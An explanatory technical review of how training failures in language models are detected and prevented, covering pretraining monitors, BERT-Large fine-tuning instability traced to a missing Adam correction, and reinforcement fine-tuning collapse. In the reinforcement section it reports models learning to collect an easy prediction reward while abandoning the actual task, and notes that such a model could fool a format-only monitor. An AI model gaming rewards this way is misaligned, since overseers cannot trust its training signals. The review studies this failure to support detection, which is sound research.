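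These experiments support controlling stable rank to prevent failures more than monitoring it to predict them. The published measurements of its fall come from the 5-million-parameter model, and all four tests used setups known to fail. Resetting the singular values also changes the weights in many ways, so its success doesn't prove that low stable rank caused the failures. Qiu and colleagues found the measure unreliable in their two failures. In the GPT-2 model, stable rank was around 9 in both the stable and the unstable run, and in the Qwen2.5 model it didn't fall sharply until just before the failure.

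### Loss curves that should coincide

Small models can also show what a healthy run of a larger model should look like. Larger models usually have a lower loss throughout training, so comparing their raw loss curves with those of smaller models reveals little. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that the curves of small models of different sizes nearly coincide after rescaling, with the remaining differences coming mostly from the seed. "Collapse" here refers to this overlap, not to a training failure.

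Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, extended this to language models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. They divide each loss by the run's final loss and plot it against the fraction of training completed. The curves coincide if the models share a learning-rate schedule, a ratio of training tokens to parameters, and a third quantity,

$$\tau = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda T},$$

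where $\eta$ is the peak learning rate, $\lambda$ the weight decay and $T$ the number of steps. This $\tau$ is unrelated to the logit limit in QK-Clip. It indicates the fraction of a run over which the optimiser averages its updates before weight decay makes them fade. For K2-V2 it was about 0.107. The K2 Team had tuned it because poor values caused more spikes in small models.

The final loss is still unknown during a run, so Bergsma and colleagues divide the loss curve by the number that makes it best match a small model's curve from 25 to 50 percent of training. The comparison is therefore most useful in the second half of a run.

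Comparing the loss curve of a 1.8-billion-parameter model with that of a 500-million-parameter model revealed a problem that the larger model's curve alone showed much later. The larger model's loss rose visibly only after 90 percent of training, and only when the curve was smoothed. The comparison showed the run departing from the smaller model's curve at around 60 percent, roughly 125 billion tokens earlier. The departure coincided with a restart on a different allocation of processors, and the team traced it to an error in the program that computes the loss, which occurred only at certain batch sizes per processor. After they fixed the error and resumed from an earlier point, the curve followed the smaller model's closely.

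This failure was unplanned, unlike those used to test spectral alignment. The account suggests that the comparison mainly helped the team find the cause after it had noticed the rise, and there is no test of a preset alarm. Model size was also irrelevant to the failure, except that the smaller run happened to avoid the faulty setting.

A model's loss curve can also depart from the common curve harmlessly. Among models trained on 234 tokens per parameter, the larger ones departed late in training because their loss on the training data improved unusually fast, while their loss on new data remained as expected. At 20 tokens per parameter, the curves differed slightly at the start, probably because warm-up took up different fractions of the runs. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* also reports that small mistakes in scaling the hyperparameters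 can visibly separate the curves, even when they barely affect the final loss.

Four K2-Horizon models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, also followed nearly the same rescaled curve. This is somewhat surprising, because their ratio of tokens to active parameters ranged from about 680 to 5,800, and Bergsma and colleagues had found that this ratio changes the curve's shape. The four included the 7-billion-parameter model, which had 43 rollbacks. A run can therefore match the curve and still have had spikes, especially when, as here, the curve leaves out the abandoned branches. The method is better suited to detecting slow deterioration.

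### The signals compared

No one has published a trial that fixed an alarm threshold in advance for any signal in the table and then counted hits, misses and false alarms on new pretraining runs. The same is true of the rounding error that grew before late failures. Zhao and colleagues ran such a trial for other monitors, and the best one missed more than half of the failures. Lead times also depend on batch size and learning rate, so a thousand steps of warning in one model may not be comparable to a thousand in another.

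| Signal | What it detects | Lead time | Largest model tested | Known false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest attention logit | Growing attention logits | Not measured | 1.04 trillion parameters | 26 to 28 heads above 100 in a healthy 7-billion-parameter model |
| Loss score above 5 | Loss spikes already under way | None | 375 billion | 226 episodes but one rollback in the 3.7-billion-parameter run |
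| Gradient norm | Loss spikes | At most 10 steps | 375 billion | Not counted |
| Spectral alignment | Loss explosions | About 570 and 4,300 steps | 0.5 billion | None in two healthy runs |
| Stable rank | Exploding gradients and loss | About 10,000 steps before the loss failed, in one run | 5 million (3 billion for the remedy) | About 9 in a healthy run, the same as in a failing one |
| Departure from the rescaled loss curve | Slow deterioration of the loss | 30 percent of one run | 1.8 billion for a failure | Late departures at 234 tokens per parameter, and early ones from different warm-up |

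## Supervised fine-tuning: the unstable runs of BERT-Large

Large pretraining runs cost too much to repeat, but fine-tuning a model of a few hundred million parameters takes at most a few hours, so researchers can rerun it with different seeds and count the failures. They first did this on a large scale with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

BERT learns by filling in missing words. To fine-tune it for a classification task, engineers add a small output layer with random starting weights and train the whole model on labelled examples. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes. BERT-Base has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 110 million parameters, while BERT-Large has 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 340 million parameters.

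Devlin et al. tested BERT-Base and BERT-Large on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and found that fine-tuning BERT-Large was "sometimes unstable on small datasets". They therefore ran it several times with different initial output-layer weights and data orders, and kept the run with the best validation score. They gave no failure rate and reported no such problem with BERT-Base. BERT-Large scored higher than BERT-Base on every task, but part of its lead on the small datasets may come from keeping the best of several runs.

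### Counting the failures

Three of the small GLUE tasks appear in most of the later experiments. The model predicts whether one sentence implies another in RTE (about 2,500 training examples), whether two sentences mean the same thing in MRPC (3,700), and whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA (8,600). A failed run does no better than always giving the most common answer, which is right 53 percent of the time on RTE.

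Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) fine-tuned BERT-Large 20 times per task in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*. With at most 5,000 training examples, five runs failed on a sentiment task and two on a sentence-similarity task. When they fine-tuned the model on a larger labelled dataset before the target task, one run failed on the sentiment task and none on the similarity task. The drop from five to one could be chance, but failures also became rarer across the other tasks.

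The largest count comes from *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020), which fine-tuned BERT-Large 2,100 times. It used separate seeds for the output layer's starting weights and for the order of the data. It ran all 625 combinations of 25 seeds of each kind on each of RTE, MRPC and CoLA, and all 225 combinations of 15 seeds of each kind on SST, a sentiment task with 67,000 examples.

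Some runs failed on each of the three small tasks. On MRPC and RTE, runs with the worst seeds were more likely to fail than to beat guessing. The two kinds of seed mattered about equally. On RTE, the standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 percentage points over all runs, and 6.6 or 6.7 when one of the two seeds was fixed. The output layer holds only 0.0006 percent of the model's parameters, so the starting values of a tiny part of the model can decide whether a run succeeds. On SST, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

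Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds are better than others, but this evidence is weaker. They compared the best and worst of 25 seeds after seeing the results, which amounts to choosing one of 300 possible pairs. After correcting for that choice, only two of their eight comparisons remain significant. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found no seed that did better across tasks.

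### Why forgetting and small datasets were not the cause

One popular explanation was catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning destroys what the model learned in pretraining. *Mixout* (Lee, Cho and Kang, 2019) seemed to support this explanation, because it had stabilised fine-tuning by randomly resetting parameters to their pretrained values.

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) checked for forgetting in three failed and three successful RTE runs. The failed models had become much worse at filling in missing words. Restoring the top ten or so of the 24 layers to their pre-trained weights was often enough to recover this ability, so the damage was confined to the upper part of the network. The successful models had also lost some of the ability, but much less.

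The failed runs had also never learned the new task. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from giving each of two answers a probability of one half. A model that forgets old skills while learning a new one should at least fit the new training data. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that failed optimisation caused the forgetting. Dodge and colleagues call such runs diverged, although the loss got stuck instead of rising.

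The other explanation was that fine-tuning on small datasets is inherently unstable. Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and trained on each with 25 random seeds. With the usual three epochs (passes through the data), many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained for as many steps as on the full datasets, only one run failed on CoLA and none failed on the other two. They repeated the test on SciTail, a set of science questions.

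| Training examples | Epochs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,596 | 3 | 95.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 69.8 | 17.9 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 87.5 | 0.9 |

Training on fewer examples lowered the accuracy, but the instability came from training for fewer steps. Longer runs also had a slower warm-up, because warm-up took a fixed 10 percent of each run. On 1,000 examples, it lasted about 19 steps in the short runs and over 400 in the long ones. So the experiment doesn't show whether the extra steps helped by giving the model more time to recover or by raising the learning rate more slowly.

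### Adam's missing correction

The start of training was a problem because the BERT code left out a step of Adam. Adam's running averages of the gradient, $v$, and of its square, $u$, both start at zero, so at first they are too small. If a parameter's gradient is always $g$, then after $t$ steps

$$v=(1-\beta_1^t)\,g,\qquad u=(1-\beta_2^t)\,g^2 .$$

Standard Adam divides each average by its bracket, which gives exactly $g$ and $g^2$. Without this bias correction, the update is too large by a factor of

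$$\frac{1-\beta_1^t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}} .$$

With the usual $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, a constant gradient of 1 gives $v=0.1$ and $u=0.001$ after one step. The parameter then moves by $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}\approx3.2$ times the learning rate instead of 1 times. This factor rises to about 6.6 around step 12, because $v$ approaches 1 much faster than $u$ does, and then slowly falls towards 1.

Warm-up keeps the learning rate close to zero in the first steps, so the error has little effect there. The table below shows the calculation for the settings Mosbach and colleagues used for RTE, where a run lasts about 467 steps and warm-up about 47. Learning rates are in units of $10^{-5}$.

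| Step | Intended learning rate | Factor without correction | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 3.2 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| 47 | 2.00 | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 250 | 1.03 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

An engineer who chose a peak of $2\times10^{-5}$ was therefore training at up to $9.3\times10^{-5}$, well above the highest rate that Devlin and colleagues had tried, $5\times10^{-5}$. On a dataset like MNLI, with 392,000 examples, warm-up lasts thousands of steps. The factor is about 1.01 by the end of warm-up, so the omission does almost no harm.

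*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested the correction with 50 seeds on each of four small tasks. Without it, 48 percent of the RTE runs scored below 55 percent, close to guessing. The correction made results vary much less between seeds on all four tasks. It made no difference on the full MNLI dataset, as expected from the arithmetic. The error had spread from the original BERT code into several widely used libraries, so many published results on fine-tuning instability came from code that contained it.

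### How far a better recipe helped

With the correction, BERT-Large averaged 69.5 percent on RTE over 20 seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A single run at chance level would have raised the standard deviation to nearly 4, so probably none failed. Training for longer, or resetting the top few layers to random weights before fine-tuning, raised the average to between 72 and 73 percent. Zhang, Wu and colleagues suspect the top layers are too specialised for the pretraining task. They also found that Mixout and similar remedies helped less once Adam was corrected, so they had probably been compensating for the faulty optimiser.

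Mosbach and colleagues combined the correction with 20 epochs instead of three and compared the result with the original recipe over 25 seeds.

| Task | Original mean | Original standard deviation | New mean | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 90.3 | 0.8 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 |

The original mean on RTE is below the 53 percent a model would score by always giving the same answer, so most of those runs must have failed. The standard deviation was only 4.5 because failed runs get similar scores. A small spread between seeds is therefore not enough to show that a recipe is stable.

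The remaining variation has a different cause. Runs that reached almost zero training loss still differed in accuracy on new examples. On RTE's 278 validation examples, 2.7 points is seven or eight answers.

The corrected optimiser did not make every large model stable. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also used it to fine-tune four other models of the same generation. On CoLA, ELECTRA-Large averaged 62.1 with a standard deviation of 20.4, about what two complete failures in 20 runs would produce, and resetting its top layers barely helped.

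### Small gradients as a warning

In failed runs, the gradients nearly vanished in the lower layers but stayed large in the top layers. This explains why the forgetting was confined to the top of the network. Mosbach and colleagues regard the vanishing gradients as the cause of the failures. The vanishing gradients may also be a consequence of overly large early steps, which could have pushed the model into a region where the lower layers receive almost no gradient. In a two-dimensional slice of the loss surface, the failed and successful models sat in separate valleys with a barrier between them.

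Small gradients in the first steps did not distinguish the failed run from the successful one. In the successful RTE run that Mosbach and colleagues plotted, the gradients were also small until about step 70, or 15 percent of the run. They then grew, and by the end were nearly 100 times larger than in the failed run. An alarm triggered by small gradients in the first 70 steps would have stopped both runs. A later alarm might have stopped only the failed run, but the comparison covers one failed and one successful run for each model, without a preset threshold.

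A low gradient norm can even be a good sign. *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (2024), a study of fine-tuning small language models, found that runs with a lower learning rate had lower gradient norms early on and better final scores. Those runs differed in their settings, not just their seeds, but the result is another reason not to treat small gradients as a general warning sign.

The validation score is simpler to use. On CoLA, Dodge and colleagues could use it to recognise failed runs halfway through the first of three epochs. They recommend starting many runs and continuing only the best. On MRPC, with enough compute for 20 full runs, the best plan was to start 41 and continue 11 of them after 30 percent of training. The validation score detects a failure only after it has happened, but that is often good enough in fine-tuning because a restart takes little compute.

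### Was size the cause?

There is little evidence that BERT-Large was less stable than BERT-Base. Mosbach and colleagues write that earlier work had seen no instability in BERT-Base and that their own experiments confirmed this, but they don't show the results or say how many runs they made. Phang and colleagues give scores for the 12-layer model but no failure rates. The other two studies counted failures only in large models. Even a proper comparison of Base with Large could not separate the effects of depth and width, because BERT-Large has more of both.

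Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) varied size systematically in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* They pretrained five sizes of BERT, from four layers to 24, with ten seeds each, and fine-tuned every model five times per task. On MNLI, two runs that differed only in the fine-tuning seed disagreed on 7.2 percent of examples at the smallest size and 8.6 percent at the largest. But the standard deviation of overall accuracy was only 0.2 or 0.3 points at every size, so none of the 50 runs at each size can have failed completely. All three datasets were large, so the study didn't test the conditions under which BERT-Large fails.

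The missing bias correction can't by itself explain a difference between the two sizes, because it enlarges the updates of any model by the same factor. If BERT-Base was stable with the same code, it must have tolerated a higher effective learning rate than BERT-Large could. That would match Wortsman and colleagues' finding that larger models fail at lower learning rates in pretraining. Raising BERT-Base's learning rate until it failed would have tested this, but none of these studies reports doing so.

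### Current language models

Little recent work compares the stability of supervised fine-tuning across model sizes. The closest is *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge at the company Baseten. They fine-tuned six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples from one of four customer datasets. They tested both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

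The 288 full fine-tuning runs are the closer comparison with BERT. All of them improved on the pretrained model, whatever its size, at learning rates of up to $10^{-4}$. Some had fewer than 100 steps, so short runs are not always unstable. However, the datasets were unusually clean because the team had refined each example until it passed an automatic evaluation.

LoRA failed only at the highest of five learning rates, $3\times10^{-3}$. Of 144 runs at that rate, 38 ended no better than the pretrained model, and another 24 finished with a validation loss well above their own minimum. Those 24 came mainly from the larger models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama failed in all 16 of its runs at this rate, across four datasets and four batch sizes.

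O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to larger models having lower optimal learning rates, but in their own LoRA measurements the best rate stayed at about $10^{-3}$ from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A better explanation is that the best rate stays the same while the highest safe rate falls, so larger models have less room for error. A team that tuned the learning rate on a small model would find the right value for a larger one but overestimate how far the rate could safely rise above it.

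The learning-rate schedule also matters near that limit. Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at $3\times10^{-3}$ without lowering the rate during the run left the loss 1.7 to 5.0 above its best value. Lowering the rate along a cosine curve reduced the final loss by about 2 on average. At the recommended $10^{-3}$, LoRA also trained successfully on mixture-of-experts models with up to 235 billion parameters, though the two largest models had only one run per dataset at that rate.

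Each setting had a fixed seed, so the study can't show how often a normal learning rate fails by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows that seeds still matter in current fine-tuning. It describes three runs of a Greek-language reasoning model that differed only in their seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. With only three runs, the true standard deviation of accuracy could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. To find out whether such variation grows with model size, someone would have to repeat the many-seed BERT experiments on several sizes of a current model.

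## Reinforcement fine-tuning at three sizes

In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model learns from its own attempts, so when it starts to fail, its training data also gets worse. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a single-author preprint that the independent researcher Yu Wang posted in July 2026, compares such failures across model sizes. It lists 74 training runs, nearly all on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. Wang published a digital fingerprint of many predictions before the runs finished, so readers can check that those predictions didn't change. But no other group seems to have repeated the work at the same three sizes.

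### A small reward for predicting what comes next

Most of the runs use ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model reads a description of its surroundings, types a command and reads the result, up to 50 times per attempt. It earns 10 points for completing the task and none for failing, and it loses 0.1 points for each invalid command. At each training step, the model makes four attempts at each of eight tasks. A run lasts 150 steps and uses about a quarter of the usual training budget for ALFWorld. All three model sizes use the same settings, including a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

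At first the model fails most tasks, and a score of zero gives no hint about which commands were useful. A common remedy is to add a small reward at every command. In Wang's version, the model also predicts what it will observe next, such as its location and whether any objects will be visible. A program compares the prediction with what actually happens and gives it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The added reward is

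$$r_t=\lambda\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}),\qquad \lambda=0.1,$$

so the model gains whenever a prediction is better than the one before. Over a whole attempt the intermediate scores cancel, leaving $\lambda(\Phi_T-\Phi_0)$, which cannot exceed 0.1. That looks harmless next to 10 points for success.

### Why shrinking the reward doesn't help

The trouble comes from GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to an older method, PPO. PPO trains a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO instead compares each attempt with others at the same task. If the attempts in a group earn rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, attempt $i$ gets the normalised score

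$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, here $10^{-6}$. The update makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

| Rewards of four attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.011 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.11 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
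| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2.5 | 4.33 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

Multiplying the rewards in the first row by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the normalised scores stay the same. Reducing $\lambda$ therefore doesn't weaken the prediction reward in a group where every attempt fails, unless $\lambda$ is so small that $\epsilon$ or the penalty for invalid commands dominates. The third row shows that the best of four failures, ahead by a few hundredths of a point, is reinforced nearly as strongly as a success. If one attempt does succeed, its 10 points dominate the standard deviation, and a prediction difference of 0.03 adds less than 0.01 to the normalised scores.

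Dividing by the standard deviation is much less dangerous when the only reward is for winning or losing. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the scores are zero. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) calculates that when results are mixed in a group of up to 16, rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at least 0.24, so dividing by it enlarges differences about fourfold at most.

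Researchers had already criticised the division for other reasons. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. It proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable.

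The software in Wang's experiments strengthens the effect further because it treats every command as a separate sample and normalises the rewards for all the commands in a group's four attempts together, up to 200 values. The largest possible normalised score among $n$ values is $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 1.73 for four values, as in the third row of the table, and about 14 for 200. In groups where every attempt failed, the measured scores reached 5 to 9 in magnitude, compared with about 0.1 without the division. The limit of 0.1 on the total prediction reward does not prevent this, because GRPO here uses the rewards for single commands, which can vary a lot even when they nearly cancel over an attempt.

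### Perfect predictions and no completed tasks

When all four attempts at a task fail, the update reinforces whatever improved the predictions. The model moves towards situations it can predict easily and completes fewer tasks. All four attempts then fail on more tasks, which gives the prediction reward even more influence. At all three sizes, training ended with perfect predictions, no completed tasks and attempts that used all 50 commands.

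Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model alongside a healthy one. The collapsed model visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for the healthy model, and repeated its previous command 93 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent. Only 0.5 percent of its commands were invalid, compared with 17 percent for the healthy model, so a monitor that checked only for well-formed commands would have rated the collapsed model higher.

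Several changes to the 4-billion-parameter runs help locate the cause. The table gives each run's average success rate over its last six checks, with 32 attempts per check.

| Run at 4 billion parameters | Success (percent) |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5 |
| Prediction reward, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.0 |
| Prediction reward, $\lambda=0.01$ | 1.0 |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6 |
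| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6 |
| Prediction reward, ignoring groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6 |

Removing the division prevented the collapse completely, while making the reward ten times smaller had no effect. Although each row is a single run, the differences are large enough to be strong evidence for the explanation from GRPO's formula. Other training methods fit the pattern. One that kept the division within groups also collapsed, while three without it did not, including one that normalises over the whole batch. The prediction reward brought no benefit even when it no longer caused collapse.

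A random reward that varied as much as the prediction reward lowered success to 23.4 percent but didn't lock the run. So amplified noise is harmful, but the lock seems to require a reward the model can learn to collect without doing the task.

Once a run had locked, nothing Wang tried revived it. In one case, Wang removed the division 70 steps after success first reached zero, and success was still zero at the next eleven checks. By then the predictions were always right and every attempt failed, so the remaining rewards contained almost no information about the task. Phasing out the prediction reward worked only when Wang finished early, while success was still rising.

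*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) provides independent evidence from a different model family and task. Yu trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems and subtracted a small penalty for long answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest then gets the best score. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 71.5 percent to an average of 8 percent over four runs, with answers only 3 to 18 tokens long. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to zero on harder problems within 30 steps. Without the division, neither model collapsed, though Yu ran each of those tests only once.

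Yu's results also suggest that a larger model can look less prone to this problem than a smaller one because the test is too easy for it. On the easier problems, the 7-billion-parameter model already answered 91 percent correctly, and at most one group in 32 failed entirely, so the length penalty had little chance to dominate. The type of reward matters too. When Yu favoured long wrong answers instead of short ones, accuracy held up in the single run tested, presumably because a padded answer can still be correct.

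The collapse looked different in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model searches for products and gets partial credit for a close match. Wang tested only the 4-billion-parameter model there. With 1,000 products, its success rate never rose above 10 percent, compared with 60 percent for the baseline. With 1.18 million products, its success rate roughly matched the baseline for about 60 steps, then fell to zero by around step 105. Failed attempts rarely earn identical task rewards in WebShop because of the partial credit, so the mechanism must be slightly different. Wang attributes the collapse to the prediction rewards varying more than the task rewards. This is plausible, but the logs don't show how much each reward contributed to the variation.

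### The wrong order of collapse

Wang predicted that weaker models would collapse sooner, with the 8-billion-parameter model last. Instead, the order was 1.7 billion, 8 billion, then 4 billion.

| Parameters | Success without the prediction reward | Highest early success with it | Decline began | Success first reached zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.9 percent | no lasting gain | step 15 to 20 | step 30 |
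| 4 billion | 42.9 percent | 34.4 percent | about step 45 | step 85 |
| 8 billion | 45.0 percent | 40.6 percent | about step 48 | step 65 |

The baseline scores here come from a separate test on 140 games, which is more reliable than the checks during training. In those checks, the 8-billion-parameter baseline scored only 32.8 percent.

Wang's revised explanation is that collapse depends on how quickly a model learns the task relative to how quickly it learns to be predictable. The largest model learns both quickly, so it need not collapse last. This may be right, but Wang proposed it after seeing the result, and the order of the two larger models could easily be chance. With a second seed, the 4-billion-parameter model first reached zero at step 55, earlier than the 8-billion-parameter one. Changing the number of attempts per group moved the 4-billion-parameter collapse to step 80 or 135.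 If collapse is instead defined as the start of the decline, the original prediction was right, but the gap between the two larger models is weak evidence because it was only three steps and the checks were five steps apart.

A test on the smallest model would have revealed this failure within 30 steps, but it wouldn't have shown when the larger models would fail.

### The same signal as an extra loss

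The second failure appeared only in the largest model. In this setup, Wang trained the model to reproduce the correct predictions directly, as in supervised fine-tuning, instead of using them as a source of reward. This extra loss had a weight of 0.1, which does affect training because the loss doesn't pass through GRPO's normalisation.

At 4 billion parameters, all ten ALFWorld runs with an extra loss remained stable. Three used the true predictions, and seven used placebos, such as predictions shuffled between steps or strings of random words. On the 140-game test, the three runs with true predictions completed 68.6, 57.9 and 52.1 percent of the games, while baselines with the same seeds completed 42.9, 40.7 and 48.6 percent. The placebo runs did at least as well on average as the runs with true predictions, and the best placebo run, which used random words, completed 87.1 percent, so the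 extra training evidently helped for some reason other than knowledge about the household.

Wang then used the same recipe at 8 billion parameters. The last column again shows the average over the last six checks.

| Run at 8 billion parameters | Seed | Course of the run | Final success (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True predictions, full weight | 0 | zero from step 20 to the end | 0 |
| True predictions, full weight | 42 | zero from step 20 to 30, then recovered | 72.4 |
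| True predictions, full weight | 96 | led the other runs up to step 40, then zero from about step 85 | 0 |
| True predictions, half weight | 0 | dipped and recovered | 65.1 |
| Shuffled predictions, full weight | 0 | no collapse | 78.6 |
| Predictions in the prompt, no extra loss | 0 | no collapse | 47.4 |

On the 140-game test, the run with seed 42 completed 85.0 percent of the games, 40 percentage points more than the baseline. Training with shuffled predictions reached 79.3 percent, so here too the benefit didn't depend on correct content. But only the runs with true predictions at full weight locked.

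The run with seed 0 stayed at zero for 130 steps. Its policy entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.03, and its responses shrank from 179 tokens per command to 36. Wang suggests that the task reward no longer guided training. When every attempt in a group fails and earns the same reward, GRPO gets no gradient from that reward, so only the extra loss still changes the model.

This may explain why seed 0 never recovered, but it explains poorly how the run with seed 96 began to fail. That run had reached a success rate of 71.9 percent. If its attempts succeeded independently at that rate, fewer than one group of four in 100 would fail entirely, so the task reward still provided plenty of guidance. The explanation applies equally to a 4-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show why size would matter.

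### Was it the size?

The fairest comparison uses only the runs with true predictions at full weight. None of three locked at 4 billion parameters and two of three did at 8 billion. If size made no difference and two of the six runs were bound to lock, both would be 8-billion-parameter runs with probability

$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}}{\binom{6}{2}}=\frac{3}{15}=0.20 .$$

If we also count the related runs with placebos or half weight, none of the ten runs at the smaller size locked and two of the five at the larger size did, and the probability is $10/105$, or about 0.10. But this comparison assumes that the placebos carry the same risk as the true predictions, which Wang doubts. Neither result is strong evidence that the larger model was more likely to lock. Three healthy runs at 4 billion parameters are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63 percent.

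The paper reports a probability of 0.11 that the half-weight and shuffled runs at 8 billion parameters would both stay healthy if each had a two-in-three risk of locking. This tests whether the content and weight of the extra loss matter, not whether size does. It also treats the two-in-three rate as known, although that rate comes from only three runs. Allowing for this uncertainty, as the calculation for size does, gives 0.30.

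The half-weight run used the same seed as a run that had locked, which suggests that the weight helps to cause the lock, as Wang concludes. But reinforcement runs with the same seed can still differ, because small differences in hardware timing can change what the model writes. Three of Yu's plain GRPO runs had the same seed and settings, yet their final accuracy ranged from 0 to 25 percent, so the half-weight run could have escaped the lock by chance.

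The difference between the sizes, if real, may only mean that a larger model's runs lock at a lower weight on the extra loss. Similarly, Wortsman and colleagues found that larger models failed at lower learning rates in pretraining. One test would be to keep raising the weight at 4 billion parameters and see whether any runs lock. If they do, a small model could stand in for the larger one. Wang didn't run this test on ALFWorld, or try the extra loss there at 1.7 billion parameters.

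More seeds would settle whether the sizes differ. With six seeds per size, a result of none at one size and four at another would have a probability of 0.03 by chance. Each run took 18 to 24 hours on eight large GPUs, so the experiment would be expensive for an independent researcher but small compared with pretraining. It would also need other model families and other ways of scoring predictions, since all of these results come from one of each.

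### Why low policy entropy was a false alarm

Researchers usually monitor policy entropy during reinforcement fine-tuning, but a fall can mean either progress or a loss of exploration. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. In one of Wang's healthy 4-billion-parameter runs, entropy fell further, to 0.04, before success rose from 28 to 59 percent. The locked 8-billion-parameter run had a similar entropy, 0.03.

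| Run | Policy entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, extra loss | 0.04 | success soon doubled |
| 4 billion parameters, prediction reward without division | 0.095 | healthy |
| Search agent | 0.070 | stopped exploring |
| 8 billion parameters, extra loss, seed 0 | 0.03 | locked |
| All three sizes after the prediction reward had locked them | 0.39 to 0.52 | zero success |

These values come from different models and tasks, so small differences between them mean little. Still, an alarm set at 0.05 would have stopped one run just before its success doubled, and it would not have gone off for the search agent. In the last row, entropy recovered after the collapse but success didn't, so a monitor that checked only current entropy could classify a locked model as healthy.

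Entropy can also miss a failure altogether. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) describes agents that write varied text for each task, but much the same text for every task. Entropy stays stable because it measures variety within one task. Final performance correlated much more closely with a measure of how well the agent's reasoning can be matched to the task that prompted it.

### A warning from three signals

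Yu Wang's warning rule combines entropy with two other measurements. It raises an alarm once all three of these have occurred in a run, though not necessarily at the same step:

- policy entropy has declined
- prediction accuracy has reached 95 percent
- the average attempt has reached 95 percent of the maximum length, or 47.5 of 50 commands

The second and third conditions keep the alarm from going off when a model becomes more confident because it is getting better at the task. Such a model finishes tasks early, so its attempts get shorter, while a model that is giving up on the task uses all its commands.

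Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs, then applied the rule unchanged to 14 other runs. The rule caught all three that collapsed.

| Collapsed run at 4 billion parameters | Notice before the collapse |
|---|---|
| Eight attempts per group | 73 steps |
| A tenth of the prediction reward | 53 steps |
| Sixteen attempts per group | 13 steps |

At the speed of these runs, 13 steps take one and a half to two hours and 73 steps take about nine to twelve. Either is long enough for an engineer to react, whereas most of the warnings from pretraining left too little time.

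The rule raised one false alarm among the 11 healthy runs, on a model that was rewarded for stating its confidence. The model's success during training matched the baseline, but it completed 38.6 percent of the games in the 140-game test, compared with 42.9 percent for the baseline. The alarm may have detected a real weakness, though the difference could be due to chance. Wang had used two of the other healthy runs to design the rule, so only nine of the 11 were independent tests.

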